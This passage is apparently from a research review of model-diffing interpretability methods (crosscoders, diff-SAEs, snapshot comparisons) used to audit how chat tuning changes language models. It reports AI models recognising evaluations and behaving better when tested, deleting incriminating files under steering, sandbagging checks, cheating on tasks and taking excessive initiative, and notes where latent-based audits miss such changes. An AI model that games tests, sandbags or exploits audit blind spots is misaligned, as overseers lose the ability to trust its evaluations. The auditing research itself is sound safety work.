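keeps the n × k highest scores in the whole batch and sets all other strengths to zero. With k = 100, each token has 100 active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold takes over from the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in its batch.

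Complete shrinkage should become rarer because a base vector that improves the reconstruction no longer adds to a penalty. In the earlier example, the loss is now just (0.3 − x)², which is smallest at x = 0.3.

Latent decoupling now uses more of the available slots. At each of the ten tokens where both models use the concept, a shared latent takes one slot and a split pair takes two. Over the whole example, the three latents that include the shared one use 20 slots, while the two split latents use 30. The crosscoder could use the ten extra slots for other concepts. Each latent in a split pair also has only half the shared latent's score, so it is less likely to be selected. However, using fewer slots requires an additional latent in the dictionary, so the split might still be better when the dictionary is very small.

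The researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size on the same activations and matched its sparsity to the L1 version, with about 99 active latents per token against 101. It reconstructed activations on held-out text slightly better, explaining 88% of the variance for the base model and 87% for the chat model, compared with 84% and 85% for the L1 crosscoder. It had only 134 chat-only latents and five base-only ones. Nearly all of the chat-only latents had error ratios close to 0. None had a reconstruction ratio in the shared range, and only one had a ratio above 0.6. The search for near-duplicate vectors found no pairs, compared with 109 in the L1 crosscoder.

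A list of 134 could be cleaner simply because it is shorter. The researchers therefore compared the 3,176 L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative decoder norms. At every threshold they tried, far more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it. An appendix gives counts at specific thresholds:

| Both ratios below | L1 latents | BatchTopK latents |
|---|---|---|
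| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

(The appendix cannot be counting exactly the same set, because at 0.8 its BatchTopK figure is 3,269.)

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, decoder length also predicted the ratios well. Its correlation had a magnitude of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio, so latents with shorter base vectors were usually more chat-specific. An auditor using this crosscoder could rank latents by decoder length and skip latent scaling, which takes several hours of computing. But using the chat-only group as a strict cut-off would miss at least 845 of the 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4, presumably because nothing forces their base vectors to shrink to a fifth of the chat length.

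The shorter list greatly helps an auditor who can inspect only 50 latents, provided the harmful latent is on it. An auditor picking 50 at random would find it 1.6% of the time from the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents and 37% of the time from the shorter list of 134. If the harmful latent is among the 845 or more that the cut-off excludes, the auditor can't find it by inspecting the shorter list.

BatchTopK does not remove the crosscoder's bias toward shared concepts, and its exclusive latents were still often more active than its shared ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, with an ordinary dense model. The standard crosscoder seemed to overestimate how much the two models had in common, and the best-performing version combined BatchTopK with a change to how it handled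 shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) still used decoder length to find exclusive latents in one of its baselines, a crosscoder with designated shared latents.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

To test whether the latents were interpretable, the researchers had a language model describe each one and then use the description to pick out the texts that activated it. They made the test harder than usual by choosing decoys close in meaning to the real examples. Only a small share of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were interpretable, whereas the researchers describe the BatchTopK ones as highly interpretable.

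They also read examples at five levels of activation, from weak to strong, guessed what each latent represented, and tested the guess on their own prompts. They published 15 of the BatchTopK latents. All 15 have error ratios within about 0.1 of zero, but their reconstruction ratios vary.

| Latent | Active on | ν_r |
|---|---|---|
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions | 0.22 |
| 24613 | harmful content in the user's message | 0.18 |
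| 20384 | stereotypes about race, gender and nationality | 0.25 |
| 7736 | sensitive subjects in general | 0.15 |
| 38009 | the end of an answer in which the model refused | 0.06 |
| 14350 | false information from the user | 0.33 |
| 62019 | the same, but more on the markers around messages | 0.22 |
| 58070 | requests that leave out necessary information | 0.38 |
| 6583 | questions about things the model cannot know | 0.25 |
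| 2138 | personal questions to the model | 0.43 |
| 69447 | the length of answer requested | 0.26 |
| 4622 | requests for detail | 0.08 |
| 10925 | requests for a summary | 0.20 |
| 54087 | requests to rewrite a text | 0.14 |
| 50586 | the end of a joke | 0.28 |

The refusal-related latents capture fairly fine distinctions. The researchers tried four prompts: how to build a bomb, why men are so evil, a remark about disliking French people, and whether sex should hurt. Latent 70149 was active only on the bomb prompt. Latent 24613 was strongest on that prompt and weak or inactive on the others. Latent 20384 was active on the prompts about men and French people, and latent 7736 on all four. Latent 38009 responds to the answer rather than the question. It was active after Gemma declined to insult the Swiss and, somewhat less, after an invented exchange in which the model refused to say where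 Paris is.

Other latents distinguish between similar questions. Latent 6583 was active when someone asked for the current gold price but not when they asked what determines it. Latent 4622 reached 82 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe and 20 on a request for a "super short" one, and was inactive on a request for a one-sentence recipe. Latent 69447 responds to the requested length and was most active on a request for a paragraph. Latent 2138 is active on questions about the model's experiences, emotions and preferences, especially questions about Gemma itself.

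Latents can be chat-specific to different degrees. Latent 2138 has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but would fail one of 0.4. The base model already represents something similar, to some extent, when it reads a personal question.

Minder and colleagues found a few readable latents in the L1 crosscoder too, including one for questions about the model itself and one for the limits of its knowledge. The five they list ranked between 1,963rd and 3,143rd of the 3,176 chat-only latents by decoder length, so an auditor who used that ranking and had time for only 50 would have missed them all. Four of the five were in the first 84 by error ratio, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers were looking for latents with low ratios.

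They used steering to test whether the directions affect behaviour. They asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" and added a latent's chat vector at the prompt tokens, at the highest strength seen in ordinary text. With latent 70149, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned specialised knowledge and safety precautions. With latent 20384, whose vector they had to multiply by five for the best effect, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. Both times the model then discussed cheese-making anyway.

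The difference between the two answers matches the latents' labels, which is good evidence that the latents represent different reasons for refusing. But the published examples cover only two of the 15 latents and one question, and steering with a vector at five times its normal maximum may have effects that the latent never has in ordinary use. Steering the chat model also does not show that the same vector would have no effect on the base model.

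### Why a chat-specific latent need not be a dangerous one

Most of the 15 latents look like things developers would want. A low ν means that a direction explains little of the base model's activations at certain tokens. It doesn't show how the model uses the concept or whether the change is harmful. Latent 14350, for example, is active when a user states something false. A model could use it to correct the user or to notice the mistake and go along with it to please them, and ν would be the same in both cases. To find out which, researchers would have to strengthen and weaken the latent and read the answers.

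A latent for harmful requests shows that the model distinguishes such requests from others, which it can do without any intent of its own. Similarly, a latent for personal questions doesn't indicate that the model has the experiences it is asked about.

Dangerous changes may also produce no chat-specific latent. Minder and colleagues suggest that long reinforcement learning could lead a model to deceive by building on concepts of deception it learned in pretraining. The base model needs such concepts to predict fiction and news reports. If training only made the chat model act on them, both models might represent deception in much the same way, and an auditor who inspected only latents with low ratios would miss the deception latent.

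### Other models and other kinds of tuning

The researchers repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on two models tuned further for a particular field. The medical model, Meditron3, was built from the Gemma 2 chat model. The reasoning model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, was built from a small DeepSeek model through extended reinforcement learning. The crosscoders for these two were trained on about 50 million tokens of chat and a similar amount of medical text or mathematical reasoning. Here, a latent is "exclusive" if its decoder lengths mark it as specific to the more heavily tuned model, and it counts as false if a ratio is above 0.6.

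| Tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 (medicine) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The pattern from Gemma holds for the Llama models, although BatchTopK does less well there, and about one in eight of its exclusive latents is false. To train it on the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers had to start with smaller decoder vectors so that training would converge. They also had to start with 1,000 active latents per token and gradually reduce them to 200 so that fewer latents would stop working.

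On the medical and reasoning models, nearly all the latents that the L1 crosscoder marked as exclusive were misclassified. The paper reports a false rate of 0.0% for BatchTopK on both models, but only because BatchTopK had no exclusive latents. Even without the decoder-length rule, only 55 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.4 for the medical model, and only two did for the reasoning model.

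Both models started from a model that already had chat or reasoning training, so there was less left to add than in a comparison with a base model. Reinforcement learning may have changed mainly when the reasoning model uses concepts it already had, and ν is poorly suited to detecting that. Training may also have added concepts that the crosscoder never learned because it is biased toward shared ones. Latent scaling cannot settle this because it applies only to latents that the crosscoder has found.

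## Measuring how much of the chat difference is explained (mid-2025)

A latent that is absent from the base model and has a clear label can still have little effect on what the chat model writes. Steering experiments had tested individual latents on a handful of prompts. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the change in behaviour the latents account for together by adding them to the base model's activations and checking how closely the result matched the chat model.

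### The patching test

The researchers run both Gemma models on the same conversation up to layer 13 of 26. The crosscoder turns the two activations into a list of latent strengths, z_j. The researchers then choose a set of latents, S, and add their chat vectors to the base activation:

h_S = h_base + Σ z_j d_j,chat (summed over the latents in S)

They put h_S into the chat model in place of its own activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities, p_S, with the chat model's normal ones, p_chat. The measure is the KL divergence,

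KL(p_S ‖ p_chat) = Σ p_S(t) log (p_S(t) / p_chat(t))

summed over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If S is empty, the chat model's later layers receive plain base activations, and the divergence is the KL gap. The score of a set of latents is the share of this gap that it closes.

Suppose an answer can only begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the chat model gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With plain base activations, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergence is 0.51. If adding some latents changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.15, so the latents have closed 70% of the gap.

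The gap doesn't cover everything that chat tuning changed, because even the empty set uses the chat model's later layers. Members of the same team gradually replaced the base model's layers with chat layers and asked the mixture who had trained it. Mixtures with fewer chat layers answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma, made by Google, only when the replacement had reached somewhere between layers 20 and 25. A perfect score at layer 13 would leave changes like this unexplained.

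### What the crosscoders captured

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 conversations, with answers written by the chat model. They averaged the divergence over whole responses and over the second to tenth tokens. It was more than three times as high over the early tokens, which fits earlier findings that base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer.

Replacing the base model's full reconstruction with the chat model's, using all of the crosscoder's latents, closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so BatchTopK's cleaner list of chat-only latents did not come from capturing more of the difference.

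The rest of the difference lies in the reconstruction errors. The two parts add up exactly:

h_chat − h_base = (ĥ_chat − ĥ_base) + (ε_chat − ε_base)

where ε is the part of an activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. When the researchers added only the second part to the base activations, it closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses than the first part had. Over the early tokens it did less than half as well. The dictionary is therefore much better at explaining how an answer opens than how it continues.

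Two parts of one difference can each close about 60% of the gap because, for small deviations, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the deviation. If each part on its own corrected half of a deviation, a quarter of the divergence would remain, and each part would score 75%. Closing 59% of the gap can thus mean correcting much less than 59% of the difference in activations.

The test also shows whether a ranking puts the influential latents first. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and compared the top half with the bottom half. Over the early tokens, the top half, about 2% of the dictionary, closed 50% of the gap, nearly two-thirds as much as the whole dictionary closed. The bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest norms did no better than those with the lowest, and sometimes did worse. Ranking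 the L1 latents by latent scaling instead fixed most of this problem, and the top-ranked latents nearly matched BatchTopK's over the early tokens.

These results are good evidence that the highly ranked latents influence ordinary chat behaviour. The score is an average, though, so it barely reflects rare behaviour. Suppose a fault appears in one response out of 10,000 and makes the divergence there 100 times its usual size. That response accounts for only about 1% of the total gap, so a dictionary could close 99% of the gap and miss the fault completely.

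### Template tokens

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents activate mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark turns in a chat model's format. In both crosscoders, most of the latents that are most chat-specific according to latent scaling also activate mainly on these tokens.

To test how much the template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's real activations at those tokens and base activations everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over the early tokens, as good as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. They excluded the first token of each answer from all the tests because the model predicts it directly from a template token, which would have made this comparison unfair. Much of the chat model's behaviour therefore depends on what it computes at a few template tokens.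 Other researchers have found that refusals rely on information the model gathers there.

This complicates any comparison with a base model that was not trained on the template. The chat model may store a summary of the request at a template marker, which the base model has not learned to do. A latent for harmful requests that is active at the marker will have a ratio ν near zero, even if the base model represents the same concept a few tokens earlier, at the end of the request. Latent scaling therefore cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat tuning from an existing concept that the model learned to represent at the marker.

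Removing the template doesn't solve the problem. In the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained without it, 1.6% of latents were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues think the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both have contributed to the lower share. For the Llama models, where some template tokens have very different embeddings (input vectors), they replaced several markers with ordinary tokens such as blank lines and rows of hash signs. These tokens are more familiar to the base model, but they move the chat model's input away from its usual format.

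### Training on the difference

A crosscoder must reconstruct both models' full activations, although an auditor is only interested in how they differ. Minder and colleagues tried to correct the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents by giving each model its own quota of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones were more often halves of shared concepts that had been split in two, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise.

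In mid-2025, members of the team tried two simpler dictionaries. One was an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone, whose latents they then sorted by latent scaling. Its chat-specific latents were readable and, unlike the crosscoder's, were not active more often than shared ones. But the SAE still has to describe the entire chat model first, and it tends to miss concepts that the base model already had but the chat model uses in new contexts. If a latent is active at 100 tokens in the chat model and the base model uses the same concept equally strongly at 80 of them, ν is 0.8, so the latent looks shared and the 20 new uses go unnoticed.

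The other was a diff-SAE, which takes the difference between the activations as its input:

Δ = h_chat − h_base

The dictionary learns to reconstruct Δ from a few latents by minimising ‖Δ − D(z)‖². A concept equally strong in both models at a token cancels out of Δ, so a latent for it would not reduce the error. In the example with 100 tokens, the 80 shared uses cancel out and the 20 new ones remain.

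The diff-SAE closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's error closed only 30%. The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in Δ, so if every direction affected behaviour equally, the unexplained 18% should leave roughly 18% of the gap, but it left 12%. The researchers took this as a hint that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect their behaviour.

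The diff-SAE also did better when the team used only each dictionary's most chat-specific latents. With ν limited to 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed 10% to 20% of the gap, while the diff-SAE closed about 40% to 60%. However, many more of the diff-SAE's latents met those limits, which could explain its advantage. As a control, the team trained a much smaller diff-SAE with 2,304 latents, the same as the number of entries in Gemma's activation vector, and kept 100 active per token. It still closed 37% of the gap with ν below 0.3, 55% with ν below 0.6 and 82% with all of its latents, so dictionary size was not the main reason for the diff-SAE's advantage.

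The test somewhat favors diff-SAEs, though, because patching needs a good copy of the difference, and a diff-SAE learns to produce exactly that. A crosscoder can rebuild both activations fairly accurately and still get the small difference between them wrong. In a separate test with a known answer, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also found diff-SAEs much better than crosscoders at isolating a planted fault, but that test used one small, narrowly tuned model and an L1 crosscoder.

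A diff-SAE also discards information, because a concept that rises from 0 to 1 produces the same Δ as one that rises from 3 to 4. An auditor has to go back to the original activations to tell a new concept from a stronger one. Reading the result is still a lot of work, since even the small dictionary has more than 2,000 latents.

### Starting where the models disagree

Other researchers in the MATS programme spent two weeks on a different way to choose latents. They trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same Gemma models. They began with a single token at which the base and chat models made very different predictions, instead of ranking the latents over a large body of text.

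At that token, they calculate how the divergence from the chat model would change if they added a little of a latent's vector, v, to the base model's activation:

∂/∂λ KL(p_base(λ, v) ‖ p_chat), at λ = 0

Here p_base(λ, v) is the base model's prediction after adding λv. To a first approximation, the latent with the most negative value moves the base model towards the chat model fastest. The last step is to steer with that latent and check whether it does.

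In one example, a user asked for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. At one point in its answer, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 99%. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, but 71% of the time when it continued from "you", so this one word was part of how the chat model refused. Steering the base model with the selected latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence at that token.

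They also worked in the other direction, collecting the tokens where a given latent mattered most and listing the words whose probability had changed. One latent seemed to suppress the word "concerns". In a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, 42% of continuations of "I'm here to help with any questions" began with "or concerns". Adding the latent reduced this to 2%. Descriptions of where a latent is active would probably not reveal this effect, since they tend to suggest only what the latent adds.

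The researchers selected another latent using prompts that asked the model to play a character. Subtracting it stopped the role-play. When they added it, the chat model went along with a bizarre request that it otherwise refused. Developers want models to role-play, so an auditor reading labels could easily overlook this latent.

Choosing latents this way saves a lot of reading, but someone must first find a prompt on which the behaviour appears. The researchers tested only a few latents and called their findings preliminary. They also thought that base and chat models differ too much for this kind of work and that checkpoints closer together would suit it better.

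### Ranking the base model's own latents

Each comparison may not require training a new dictionary. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a single SAE trained on a base model and looked for latents that became more active after fine-tuning. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

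Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They averaged each latent's activation over 44 test prompts in both models and ranked the latents by how much the average rose after fine-tuning. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly made the model before fine-tuning misaligned. Subtracting these latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

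The most influential latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona ranked tenth by increase out of 2.1 million latents. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so an auditor who read the first 50 would have seen two of the ten, including the most influential.

Unlike the steering step, the first step doesn't require a known behaviour or a way to grade it. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. An auditor could have had some warning before the behaviour appeared.

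The Gemma researchers tried a related method on chat tuning. They trained an SAE on the base model, ran it on the chat model's activations, and used latent scaling to find latents specific to the chat model. They could not interpret the results. They suggested several reasons:

- Template tokens might have distorted the latents' activity.
- The steering step might be essential.
- The difference between the two models might be too large.
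- Their SAE might have been too small or too little trained.
- They had trained it on a mixture of web text and chats, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining text.

The steering step is probably not the whole explanation, since OpenAI's ranking put important latents near the top without it. But steering reduced 1,000 candidates to ten, so most highly ranked latents were not among the strongest causes of the behaviour, even in that easy case. After chat tuning there is no single behaviour to steer towards, so the list would be harder to reduce.

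The quality of the SAE may well have mattered. OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens, about 680 times as many as were in the Gemma crosscoders' training set. However, a base model's SAE can still work after instruction tuning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs from the base and tuned versions of Dream, a language model that generates text by diffusion. On the tuned model, the base SAE performed about as well as the tuned one at every layer tested except the deepest. Still, an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation and miss the small part that is new.

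The size of the change and the template seem the most likely reasons, and they are connected. OpenAI compared two chat models separated only by a brief fine-tune. Both had been trained on the template, so its effects largely cancelled out. The Gemma researchers compared a base model, which had not been trained on the template, with a chat model that had gone through much more than a brief fine-tune. Wang and colleagues warned that realistic post-training is longer and broader than their fine-tuning and might require tools such as crosscoders. Nobody has published an experiment that changes these factors one at a time, so this explanation remains a judgement.

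A better reference model can make the ranking cleaner. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter cancel out. It's hard to say what the equivalent copy would be for full chat tuning.

### New concepts or old ones in new places

Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that their crosscoder cannot tell a concept that chat tuning created from an old one that has started to appear at different tokens. One of the MATS researchers who worked on the token-by-token method had earlier designed a crosscoder for this question, the tied crosscoder. It has latents in groups of three, with separate strengths: s when both models use the concept, b when only the base model does, and c when only the chat model does. The group's contributions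 to the two reconstructions are

base: (s + b) d_base

chat: (s + c) d_chat

The three latents in a group share a pair of decoder vectors, so they should represent one concept, even when the two models use it at different tokens. The loss favours using s when both models are active.

Counting how often each latent is active gives a rough measure of novelty. If c is active at 20 tokens and s at 100, the ratio of c's count to s's is 0.2. A concept that only the chat model used would have a very high ratio, because s would rarely be active.

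The researcher trained 16,384 such groups on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Group 10615, with a ratio of about 0.2, was active in the chat model when the assistant refused a request. On ordinary web text, its base latent was active on refusals in question-and-answer exchanges. Group 14643 was also active on refusals in chats, but in the base model it was active on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat tuning seems to have built the assistant's refusals from several kinds of refusal the base model had already learned from the web.

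A small experiment supports the idea that a model can appear to have new concepts when only its use of existing ones has changed. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Gemma to predict "blue" and "green" where they belonged, and another to swap them half the time. Neither copy needed a new concept of colour, but a standard crosscoder gave each an exclusive latent for blue and green. The two latents' vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

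In the tied crosscoder, every concept that the chat model used alone was one that both models used together more often. Taken literally, this means chat tuning created no entirely new concepts. But the loss favours the shared latent, and the researcher suspected that weakening this preference might reveal some new concepts. A group could also combine two concepts that are only similar, such as refusals and disclaimers, and so make a new concept look like one the base model already had. The evidence that chat tuning reuses concepts is strong for refusals and suggestive for the rest.

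The answer may also depend on how developers train the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The fine-tuning drew on an existing persona when they trained a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a Qwen base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with reinforcement learning. The supervised version had many latents that were strongly specific to it. The reinforcement-learning version had far fewer, and mostly changed how much it used the shared latents. If that holds more widely, a search for new concepts will be least useful for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that leaves the most room for unintended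 habits.

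## Comparing snapshots of one training run (2025 to 2026)

The difference between a base model and a finished chat model builds up over days or weeks of training. Developers save snapshots along the way, and an auditor with access to them can compare neighbouring snapshots instead of only the first and last. Each comparison covers less training, so fewer latents should change, and the auditor knows which stage changed them. If a latent for flattery grows between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference tuning, the auditor would examine the preference data first.

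### How slow drift escapes notice

A latent's average activation varies a little by chance, so an auditor has to ignore changes below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and over 21 snapshots a latent's average starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.1 from each snapshot to the next. An auditor who compares only consecutive snapshots would ignore all 20 changes, even though the average triples to 3.0, a total rise of ten times the threshold.

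Lowering the threshold would detect the drift but also produce more false alarms. If chance pushes one unchanged latent in 1,000 past the current threshold, a dictionary of 16,000 latents already produces 16 false alarms in one comparison and 320 in 20. Comparing snapshots that are further apart as well adds fewer false alarms and is the best way to notice a gradual change. The latent here rises by 0.5 every five snapshots, which is easy to see. Neighbouring snapshots are still best for dating a sudden change.

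Comparing SAE latents across snapshots requires each latent to mean the same thing in every snapshot. The simplest way to ensure this is to train one SAE on a single snapshot and use it on all the others, but it will miss concepts that its own snapshot lacked. Barez and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, starts each snapshot's SAE from the previous snapshot's, so that the latents stay matched as their directions move. A crosscoder can also learn one dictionary for several snapshots together. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues that this averages away the rotation and specialisation of individual latents, which separate dictionaries preserve. That seems too strong, since a crosscoder has a decoder vector for each snapshot and can represent a rotation, but it does give each latent only one activation strength per token, shared by all snapshots.

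### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used a single SAE in this way on a commercial model before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The audit came to focus on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. As training went on, the model wrote more often that a scenario looked like a test. When a model writes this, it rarely does anything harmful in the same scenario, so its test results may be better than its behaviour in ordinary use.

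The researchers trained the SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. They then compared the final model with an early post-training snapshot rather than the base model, so the comparison leaves out anything that training changed before that snapshot. On several sets of text, they averaged each latent's activation over all tokens and ranked the latents by how much the average had changed.

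Four of the sets tempted the model to misbehave. The "synthetic honeypots", for example, were invented situations in which an AI agent had a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. Four latents related to fake or fictional material stood out. The table gives their ranks among the latents that had grown most, where they reached the top ten:

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
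|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

One of the four latents has the index number 1,016,802, so the dictionary had more than a million latents. An auditor reading only the first ten would have found these four. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being in a test cannot explain the increase. However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the increase may partly reflect the model learning to recognise that style.

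The other entries in the top tens included latents for colons in structured data, word fragments, C# code and sexual role-play. On random chat questions, the latents that grew most mainly represented the format of the conversation, and none of the four made the top ten. The researchers therefore narrowed a broad update to something readable largely through their choice of prompts. They were also helped by seeing evaluation awareness rise in the model's answers. An auditor without that hint might have picked other prompts, or dismissed a latent for machine-generated text as harmless.

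The latents that shrank on the honeypots included one for "mystical", often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interpreted both decreases as signs of real improvement.

The researchers also compared outputs, using the same arithmetic as ALE to exaggerate the changes between an earlier model and the final one. The exaggerated model mentioned being in a test more frequently, and often did so earlier in its answer. It was also blunter, and sometimes began by offering the user a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this bluntness probably came from training against sycophancy.

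### What suppressing awareness did

A latent can grow without affecting behaviour, so Anthropic tested the effect by steering the model away from each of 14 directions at every token. These were the four latents, six others related to fiction or simulation, and four vectors made by subtracting activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

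Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test on more than 80% of the 100 honeypot prompts and misbehaved on none. Suppressing any of the directions made these mentions less frequent. Suppressing some also caused misbehaviour, usually on 1% to 5% of prompts and at most on 8% or 9%. In one case the model deleted incriminating files that it had previously refused to touch. Ten randomly chosen latents, suppressed at the same strength, reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these effects.

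Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on the 50 research-sabotage prompts, which is only one or a few prompts, and left it at zero on the financial-crime prompts. Even the steered Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which without steering misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on the early snapshot, which mentioned tests less often than the final model and misbehaved slightly even without steering. With evaluation awareness suppressed, its misbehaviour rose further than the final model's, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. If evaluation awareness alone explained the final model's better behaviour, suppressing it should have made the two snapshots behave about equally badly. The final model still behaved better, so Anthropic concluded that training had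 also improved it in ways unrelated to awareness.

A direction that changes behavior under steering may matter less when the model runs without steering. To check, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the early snapshot and looked at those that did not mention a test. The four latents' activations predicted which of these answers were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly, so they explain a small part of the variation between answers.

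Anthropic suspected that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that training made this recognition more prominent. It found no growing latents for deception or secrecy, but noted that this did not rule out deception. When steered, the model mostly followed harmful instructions instead of pursuing aims of its own. Recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent. Alternatively, the vectors may mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting one removes some of the other. Anthropic thought this less likely but could not rule it out.

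### Later system cards

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic compared several post-training snapshots and inspected the ten latents that had grown most on each evaluation. Two latents for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text a model reads, ranked second and third on prompts asking the model to help deceive a user. The model may have learned to refuse such requests by treating them as attacks. A latent for storytelling ranked second on the blackmail test and on a test about framing someone for a crime.

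Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of latents over reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for evaluation awareness or deception. The storytelling result makes this less reassuring, because Anthropic suggested that the model might increasingly be treating the blackmail scenario and similar ones as low-stakes stories. That would be close to what the "fictional content" latent indicated in Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who monitors only the latents labelled "evaluation awareness" could miss the same change if it appears in a latent with a different label.

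Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning in the same comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Latents for factual accuracy and uncertainty became more active on tests of honesty, and latents for science-fiction AIs became less active on tests designed to elicit misbehavior. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of transcript, and Anthropic offered no explanation.

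For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also compared snapshots' scores to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that began to sandbag partway through training might score lower on a task than its earlier snapshots did. The researchers checked about 200 tasks and flagged a task whenever the 30th percentile of an earlier snapshot's scores was above the 70th percentile of any later snapshot's. Because this compares every earlier snapshot with every later one, it can reveal a decline too slow to see between consecutive snapshots.

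The check flagged eight tasks. Refusals explained three, even the worst snapshot did well on two others, and one came from a quirk in short contexts. The last two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not fully understand why scores had dropped on these, though a brief look suggested harmless variation. Anthropic warned that the check could still miss subtle sandbagging. It would also miss a model that underperformed from the first snapshot onwards, because the scores would show no decline.

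The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains the most discouraging result. Anthropic collected transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each off just before the misbehaviour, and had the base model and the final model each continue it. The final model cheated on tasks and took excessive initiative more often than the base model, but was deceptive or destructive slightly less often. The researchers then tried to trace these changes to particular latents and mostly failed. A latent's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and they found no clear correlation between how much a latent had grown and how strongly it affected behaviour.

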